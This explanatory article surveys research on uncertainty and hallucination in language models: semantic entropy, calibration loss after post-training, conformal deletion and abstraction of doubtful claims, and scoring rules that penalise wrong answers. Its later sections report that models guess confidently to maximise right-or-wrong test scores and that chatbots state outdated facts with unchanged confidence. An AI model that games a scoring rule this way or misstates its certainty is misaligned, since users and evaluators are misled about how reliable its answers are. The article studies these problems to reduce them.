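The order of the answers can also change the result, because the program compares each new answer only with the first one in each group. Suppose three answers date Lund's doctorate to "the late 1920s", "around 1930" and "the early 1930s", and the judging model classifies "around 1930" as equivalent to both of the others but classifies those two as different from each other. If "around 1930" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is zero. If it comes second, there are two groups and the entropy is 0.64.

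Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise the method for this dependence on order and for its sensitivity to mistakes in judging meaning. Their version lets an answer belong partly to several groups. They report that it gives more stable results in question answering, particularly when there are few answers to compare. The original method also takes a lot of computation. If all ten answers differ, its grouping step can take 90 judgements, since it compares 45 pairs in both directions.

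### What post-training does to confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, a task that rewards accurate probabilities. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training can push the probability the model assigns to a favoured answer far above the chance that the answer is right.

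OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration in a model trained on human feedback. They explained that this kind of training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Temperature scaling with a T of 2.5 largely fixed the problem in their model on three tests. At that setting, a probability of 0.98 for one of two options drops to 0.83.

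The effect depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over meanings. By this measure, a model is well calibrated if answers it gives 80% of the time, in whatever wording, are right about 80% of the time. Even small models did well if they had only been pretrained. The paper also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one further trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

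The theory behind this work predicts good calibration only when a pretrained model answers directly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the result may not apply to them.

The loss has also appeared in more recent models, and developers can correct much of it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers reduced it to 7.0% by guiding the correction with a pretrained model, Gemma 3 12B, instead of labelled answers. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with both kinds of post-training, the ECE on medical questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

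Outsiders usually can't test the leading commercial models as they were before post-training, so they can't measure what post-training changed. For models like GPT-5 mini, they have to rely on stated confidence and repeated answers to the same question.

Post-training can make agreement among repeated answers misleading too. Suppose it raises the share of a model's most common answer from 0.80 to 0.98 without making that answer correct more often. The semantic entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and the chance that ten answers all agree rises from 11% to 82%.

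### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. But a model can also learn a common misconception from its training data and repeat it every time, and the researchers say their method does not help with such errors. If the model answers "Bergen" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, whether or not Lund studied there.

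How common confabulations are depends on the model and the questions, and the evidence is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations were a large part of the errors in their tests, because semantic entropy detected errors better than a trained classifier that can also detect other kinds of error.

Semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.79 also gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that repeat. If the method can distinguish repeated errors from right answers no better than chance, but detects every other error perfectly, its AUROC is 1 − c/2, where c is the share of errors that repeat. An AUROC of 0.79 then means that c is 42%. Since the method certainly doesn't detect all other errors, the true share would be lower if repeated errors are indistinguishable from right answers.

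A model that assigns an answer a probability of 0.96 will give that answer about 96 times in 100, so asking again will rarely expose a mistake. On the medical licensing questions, 45% of GPT-3.5's answers at about this level of probability were wrong, compared with 7% of GPT-4's. A user who sees only that a model always gives the same answer therefore can't tell how likely it is to be wrong.

### Chatbots tested every day

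*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports a test that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran outside the laboratory. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and they scored the answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. If each chatbot answered every question once a day, there were about 7,700 answers.

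Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive subjects. But some answers changed from day to day. England last won a major football tournament in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. When asked for the year, several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were right or out of date.

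Comparing answers from several days would have exposed the football mistake. But day-to-day changes are only partly comparable with differences between the random draws used in semantic entropy, because companies also update their chatbots, search results change, and the right answer itself can change.

Asking the same question repeatedly may not reveal some of the other mistakes in the study. On 15 September, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model whose training data ended before July, and which doesn't search the web, would probably name Starmer every time. In some answers, Gemini and Claude gave the current weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact also found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

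Asking a different company's chatbot does not always help. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online, and counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT also misidentified an AI-generated image of the Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission. After Full Fact published corrections, some chatbots began to answer correctly, often citing its articles, but in several cases the wrong answers continued.

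## Withholding or weakening uncertain text

When the document sorter has low confidence in a label, the office can only accept the label or send the page to a clerk. Generated text allows more choices. Suppose a chatbot writes that Maria Lund earned her doctorate at Oslo in 1931, with high confidence in the university but low confidence in the year. The system can withhold the whole answer, delete the year, or replace it with "the 1930s".

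### Withholding the whole answer

For short answers, a threshold works much as it does for labels. Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy as the score, so an answer passes if its entropy is low enough. For each candidate threshold, the developers count the errors among the labelled answers that pass and calculate the same exact upper bound on the error rate that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for classifiers. They then choose the threshold that passes the most answers while keeping the bound within the target.

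Suppose developers have 1,000 labelled questions, want an error rate of at most 5%, and have fixed three thresholds in advance. For 95% confidence overall, each threshold's bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/3.

| Highest entropy accepted | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
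| 0.8 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.7% |

The developers would choose 0.5 and answer 60% of questions. At 0.8 the observed error rate is also below 5%, but the bound is not.

Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 18 errors in 600, it gives 8.8% instead of 4.9%. With this bound and a 5% target, six of their seven models had no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the TriviaQA question set.

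The next table gives results with the exact bound for six of the models, all small and from 2024 or earlier. Coverage is the average over the splits that produced a threshold.

| Model | Error rate without a threshold | Coverage at a 5% target | Coverage at a 10% target | Splits with no threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 92.9% | 0 |
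| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 83.3% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 51.7% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 56.7% | 99 |

Qwen2.5 14B made the fewest errors but had to withhold more answers than Llama to meet the 5% target, so its semantic entropy must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Llama's error rate among accepted answers was 4.2%. The threshold therefore cut wrong answers per 1,000 questions from 115 to about 30, but it also withheld about 200 right ones.

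Only one of Vicuna 7B's 100 splits produced a threshold, and its error rate on the test questions was 5.7%, above the target. The guarantee counts "no threshold found" as a success, so it can hold over all 100 splits even if the one threshold found misses the target. Developers who find a threshold only after trying several samples therefore have reason to distrust it.

A model can also learn to answer "I don't know" by itself. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that this training fixes a model's coverage (the share of questions it answers), while a separate threshold can be moved at any time. The training also makes models difficult to compare. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, the second might do just as well on its own most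 confident 5%. The researchers therefore set the threshold to give the same coverage as the trained model.

They compared confidence thresholds with TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one on token probabilities. TruthRL had a lower error rate than the semantic entropy threshold, but only because its training had also improved the answers.

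Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold on a classifier's score based on the model's internal activity. This method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, but it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes everything else in it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal prediction to delete single claims instead. The developers choose how often the remaining text must be entirely right, and the method, called conformal factuality, works as follows:

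1. The model answers a set of prompts. The developers split each answer into claims and label each claim right or wrong.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most promising score in the study was the number of times the claim reappeared in five further answers to the same prompt.
3. For each prompt, the developers find the lowest threshold that removes every wrong claim.
4. They sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With 99 prompts and a target of at most 10% faulty texts, the 90th becomes the cut-off.
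5. For a new prompt, the system deletes all claims that score below the cut-off, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

Suppose one of the 99 answers is the biography of Maria Lund. The claims that she was Norwegian and a chemist each reappeared five times, the Oslo doctorate four times, the post at Uppsala three times, the invented gold medal twice and the year 1931 once. The lowest safe threshold for this text is three, which removes the medal but also the year, which was correct. If the threshold set from all 99 prompts is four, a new text with the same scores also loses the Uppsala post, leaving only the claims that Lund was a Norwegian chemist and took her doctorate at Oslo.

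The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks as the guarantee for labels. If a new prompt resembles the other 99, there is a 90% chance that its lowest safe threshold is no higher than the cut-off, in which case no wrong claim remains.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts for each of three tasks. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies had no wrong claims. Raising that share to about 80% meant deleting around half of all claims. The deletions were spread across the biographies, most of which lost about half their content, rather than concentrated in the difficult ones. For questions that people had typed into Google, about 75% of the answers were already right, and raising that share by 15 percentage points required deleting about a quarter of the claims. In mathematics, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth.

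Deletion can also change what a text conveys. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four men with that name and added that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. A reader looking for one of the others would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

The problem is worse in a chain of reasoning. If a solution derives that a square has sides of 4 cm and then concludes that its area is 16 cm², deleting the first step leaves the conclusion without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method that requires the remaining steps to support one another, which it calls coherent factuality. Using it requires knowing which steps depend on which, and that information may not be available.

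### Strict targets and empty texts

An empty text has no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose a system has a target success rate of 95% and receives 1,000 prompts. If it returns nothing for 600 of them and 50 of the other 400 texts contain an error, it meets the target exactly. But 12.5% of the texts that users can read contain an error.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on answers that models wrote after being given relevant reference text. At strict targets, few correct claims survived with any of the confidence scores they tried, and many outputs were empty or contained too little to answer the question. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how many outputs are not empty and how many of those are free of error.

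Better scoring of the claims would save more text, but using a larger model to score them did not reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

The basic guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so results on biographies of famous people can offset failures on those of obscure people. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also sets a separate guarantee for each group, but notes that this doesn't determine how many claims are kept. A group with poor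 confidence scores may meet its target only if most of its text is removed.

### Making claims less specific

If a model is unsure of the year but sure of the decade, deleting the date discards more than necessary. Goren and colleagues developed selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one. The model states its confidence in each claim of its answer. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. For Lund's doctorate, the result might be:

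| Version of the claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Lund took her doctorate on 14 May 1931 | 35% |
| Lund took her doctorate in 1931 | 60% |
| Lund took her doctorate in the 1930s | 88% |
| Lund took her doctorate in the 20th century | 99% |

With a threshold of 85%, the system keeps "in the 1930s", the most specific version that passes. If no version passed, it would delete the claim. The model then rewrites the selected claims as continuous text.

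To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed to measure how much a vague claim still tells the reader. They estimated how many entities of the same kind a claim fits:

information = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of all such entities)

The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the total information in the new text divided by the total in the original. The counts are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. When another AI system estimated coverage from web searches for 500 cases, only about half of its estimates were within 0.05 of those from Wikidata.

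Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Selective abstraction produced a smaller area under the risk–coverage curve than deletion in every case, by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for LongFact. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Selective abstraction improved by only 7% to 8% on average over a simpler alternative, in which the model freely revised each doubtful claim.

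The remaining text can still be unreliable even when the curve improves. In a small test with ten biographies, Wikipedia did not support 81% of the claims that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote at its low reasoning setting. Keeping just the versions in which the model stated more than 80% confidence lowered that share only to 64%, and raised the average time per biography from 109 to 281 seconds.

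Vagueness can also mislead. Qwen3 30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. The version of the answer with a threshold of 90% kept the $2.8 million and dropped the $115 million. Anyone who read only that version would think the campaign had raised a small fraction of the original total.

To find out whether the vaguer answers were more useful, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs without telling it which answer was which. It preferred the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and rated the rest as ties. But for the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the original 12 times and the vaguer answer only 3 times. GPT-5.2's original answers were often about as accurate as the vaguer ones and contained more detail. The judge was a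 language model, but a person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with its majority verdict on 25.

### Where the guarantees come under strain

All these guarantees depend on labelled answers from the system that people will use, and labelling long texts is slow. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. GPT-5.2 wrote about 50 claims per biography in Goren and colleagues' test. At that length, the 99 labelled texts needed for a 1% target would contain nearly 5,000 claims.

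Goren and colleagues chose their threshold using about 55 biographies, which contain roughly 2,750 claims. Their guarantee counts each claim as a separate labelled case, but errors cluster within a biography. If the claims were independent, the standard deviation of the true error rate would be about 0.6 percentage points for a 10% target. In the extreme case where all the claims in a biography are right or wrong together, there are only 55 independent cases, and the standard deviation is about 4 points.

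A program can label more answers than people can, but the guarantee then covers only errors that the program detects. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference reached 0.6. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts a claim as correct if a factuality score passes a fixed cut-off. If a program marks every right answer as right, but also half of the wrong answers that pass the confidence threshold, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. A test on new questions won't reveal this if the same program grades them.

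Goren and colleagues checked their grader against 500 hand-labelled claims. Of the claims it accepted, 7.8% were wrong, which is too many for a target error rate of 1% or 2%. For open-ended prompts, there may be no reference answer to grade against. One of their prompts asked what social media would look like in 2035. With a threshold of 95%, the answer shrank to one sentence: "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology." Nobody can label a forecast for 2035 as right or wrong yet, so the error rate for such answers can't yet be measured at any threshold.

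The labelled prompts must also resemble future ones, and the answers must come from the same model. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3 4B, the share of error-free texts could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples restored it but left many more texts empty.

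A change sometimes has a smaller effect. When Goren and colleagues chose thresholds on LongFact and used them for biographies, the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, though less closely than on LongFact. But both sets consist of factual questions. Users of a general chatbot may ask for a biography, legal advice and a poem within the same hour, and the mix of requests changes with the news and with every new version of the model.

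A narrow service is a better candidate. Suppose a town council runs a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections, fees and opening hours from the council's own pages. Most questions recur and have one short answer that staff can look up, and the council can keep the same version of the model until it has tested a new one. Staff could label 1,000 past questions to choose a threshold, then each month check a random sample of 200 answers that the chatbot did not withhold. If they find no more than 4 errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is at most 4.5%, which meets a 5% target.

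Even there, the labels go out of date when the council changes its fees, so staff have to revise them and test the threshold again. A flood would bring a rush of questions unlike any in the sample, and the monthly check might not reveal the wrong answers until weeks later.

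## Why models guess, and how scoring rewards it

A threshold can hold back a doubtful answer only after the model has written it. Kalai and colleagues tried to explain why language models write such answers instead of replying "I don't know". They trace the errors to pretraining, which produces some false statements even if the training data contain none. They argue that the errors persist because most tests of language models give full marks for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty.

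### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues connect generating true statements with judging whether a statement is true by turning a language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and rejects it otherwise. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many false statements.

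Suppose a collection of texts states the birthdays of ten chemists, each equally often and always in the same words. Leaving out 29 February, there are 3,650 possible statements, of which 10 are valid and 3,640 are errors. A model has learned eight of the birthdays and gives each of those eight statements a probability of 0.1. It has learned that the texts mention the other two chemists, one of whom is Maria Lund, just as often, but not when they were born. It therefore spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 730 possible statements about those two, giving each a probability of 1/3,650.

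The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, here 1/3,640. To test the classifier, someone draws half of the test statements from the real texts and half at random from the errors. The classifier accepts the eight birthdays that the model has learned and rejects all the errors. It also rejects the true birthdays of Lund and the other chemist, because their probability under the model, 1/3,650, is just below the cut-off. These two make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The model generates a false birthday 19.9% of the time, about twice as often.

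Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general relationship:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the half-and-half test. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly generate.
- δ is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off with the share of the real texts that those statements make up.

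For the ten chemists, the statements above the cut-off are the eight known birthdays. They make up 80% of the texts and have a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower limit of 0.2 − 10/3,640, or 19.7%, just below the true rate of 19.9%.

The term |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. When a question has one true and one false answer, the term equals 1 and the limit is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

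### Why the factor is two

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test consists of false statements, all equally likely, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each false statement the classifier accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

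The other mistake is rejecting a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share r of the real texts. They account for r/2 of the test, since valid statements are half of it. If δ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of r to everything below the cut-off. Valid statements account for at most |V| / |E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of r is on errors. The model's error rate from this source is therefore at least twice the r/2 share of the test, minus |V| / |E|, and minus δ if the calibration is imperfect. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

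Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards accurate probabilities. If the statements above the cut-off make up 80% of real text but the model gives them a total probability of 90%, scaling their probabilities down a little would improve its logarithmic score. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which such scaling changes the score, and a well-trained model should have little left to gain from it. This is a weak form of calibration, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero.

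### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn to recognise misspelled words, and the theorem therefore allows a model to make very few spelling errors. But nobody can work out a chemist's birthday from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

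The 20% is a share of statements, not people. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 birthday statements. Of these, 200 are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 800 are about 50 famous people, with 16 statements each. The rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, although 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If someone removes one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the birthday it gives doesn't appear in the other 999. Nearly the same reasoning applies to a new statement from the same kind of text, so the chance that it concerns a birthday the model has never seen is also about 20%.

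The training data contain no clue to the right date for unseen birthdays, so the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats those dates as if they were drawn at random after training. On the half-and-half test, any classifier is then wrong about them half the time on average. If 20% of birthdays are unseen, they contribute 10 percentage points of error, which doubles to 20 under Theorem 1.

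In this argument, the model makes errors about people who are missing from the training data, not those who appear once. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate nearly equals the limit. It memorises every birthday it has seen, even if only once, and picks random dates for everyone else.

The full formula contains some corrections:

err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

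Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. The limit holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the limit is 18.9% for a billion examples but 7.7% for a million. The simple rule that the error rate is at least s is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

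Country capitals appear many times in training data, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Models often invent references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because authors and publishers repeat real ones in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such references less well than a database of titles.

A model can also be badly suited to a task in other ways. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model's probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" don't change between them. If the two beginnings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives a newer example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model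 DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

### Pretrained models and finished systems

The theorem allows systems that never hallucinate. A system that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. Its δ is large because that reply is far more common in its output than in the training data, so the lower limit on its error rate drops to zero or below. The preprint from OpenAI describes a slightly more useful system that also never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

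Adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough to stop a model from guessing. Under the theorem's assumptions, a calibrated model learns how often people decline to answer a question about Lund's birthday. That rate depends on whether the writers knew her birthday, not on whether the model has learned it. If half of the texts about her birthday state a date, the model will generate a date half the time, even if none of those texts were in its training data.

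Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to avoid hallucinations should be poorly calibrated as measured by δ, because it should generate some statements much less often than people write them. It can still attach accurate confidence scores to the answers it gives.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a random date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

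Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore ranked lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions.

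Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, gives a model the same score for making a wrong change to a program as for reporting that it couldn't find the fault. The tenth test, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

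Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but a model can have a low calibration error and still give its users false answers. If it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, its calibration error is zero.

Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but it doesn't change the scoring. If a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining.

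The weakest step in the argument is the link between test scores and model behaviour. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, so right-or-wrong scoring favours models that guess. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare otherwise identical models trained for different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from the tests.

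### Stating a penalty for errors

Some examinations discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for an answer with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, then t = L / (1 + L), and so

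L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The preprint from OpenAI gives the right formula but misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%. With the correct penalty of 3, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain.

This is Chow's rule applied to a test. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by awarding t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, abstaining scores 0.75, while the doubtful answer has an expected score of 0.6.

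Researchers had penalized wrong answers before, mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and become more cautious as the penalty rises. If the rule is hidden, a model that does well with a penalty of 1 may do badly with a penalty of 9, and developers can reasonably disagree about which penalty to use.

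They also propose applying stated penalties to the tests that developers already care about, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that does well on a separate hallucination test may still rank below one that guesses on all the other tests.

### The experiment on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four models in February 2026. They used a consistency check to reduce wrong answers. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they did not.

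The table shows average scores over all 4,326 questions, first without the check and then with it. For the last column, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
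| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, GPT-5 gave about 49 right and 44 wrong answers per 100 questions. The check reduced these to 42 and 14, removing about four wrong answers for every right one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still leave the check out, because it lowered accuracy from about 49% to 42%.

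The middle column shows that even a hidden penalty makes the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust by itself, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without any check.

The researchers also tried telling the models always to answer. Abstaining would make no sense under that rule, so they changed the check to have the model choose the better of its two answers. This raised each model's accuracy by 0.01 to 0.02. They conclude that the check helps at every penalty they tried when the rules are stated, but the improvement at a penalty of zero came from this changed check.

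All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model had a negative average score without the check, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The models answer without web search and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A model grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

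If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Jackson and colleagues called the first measure the Omniscience Index. It is the average score with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it is easy to misread. Three invented systems, none of which gives partial answers, show why:

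| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 questions | 57 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 37 | 37 | 9 |
| Abstentions | 6 | 43 | 1 |
| Net score | 20 | −17 | 81 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 46% | 90% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right one. System A has a rate of 86%, but only 37% of its replies are wrong. System B gives just as many wrong answers but has a much lower rate, because it doesn't get nearly as many questions right and abstains on about half of those it misses. System C has the highest rate of the three, although it is wrong least often. The share of wrong answers among all questions is the better measure of how often a system will be wrong.

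When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Grok 4 about 39.

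Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, this was mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Its accuracy was about 53%, so a net score of 13 means it still gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, much like System A.

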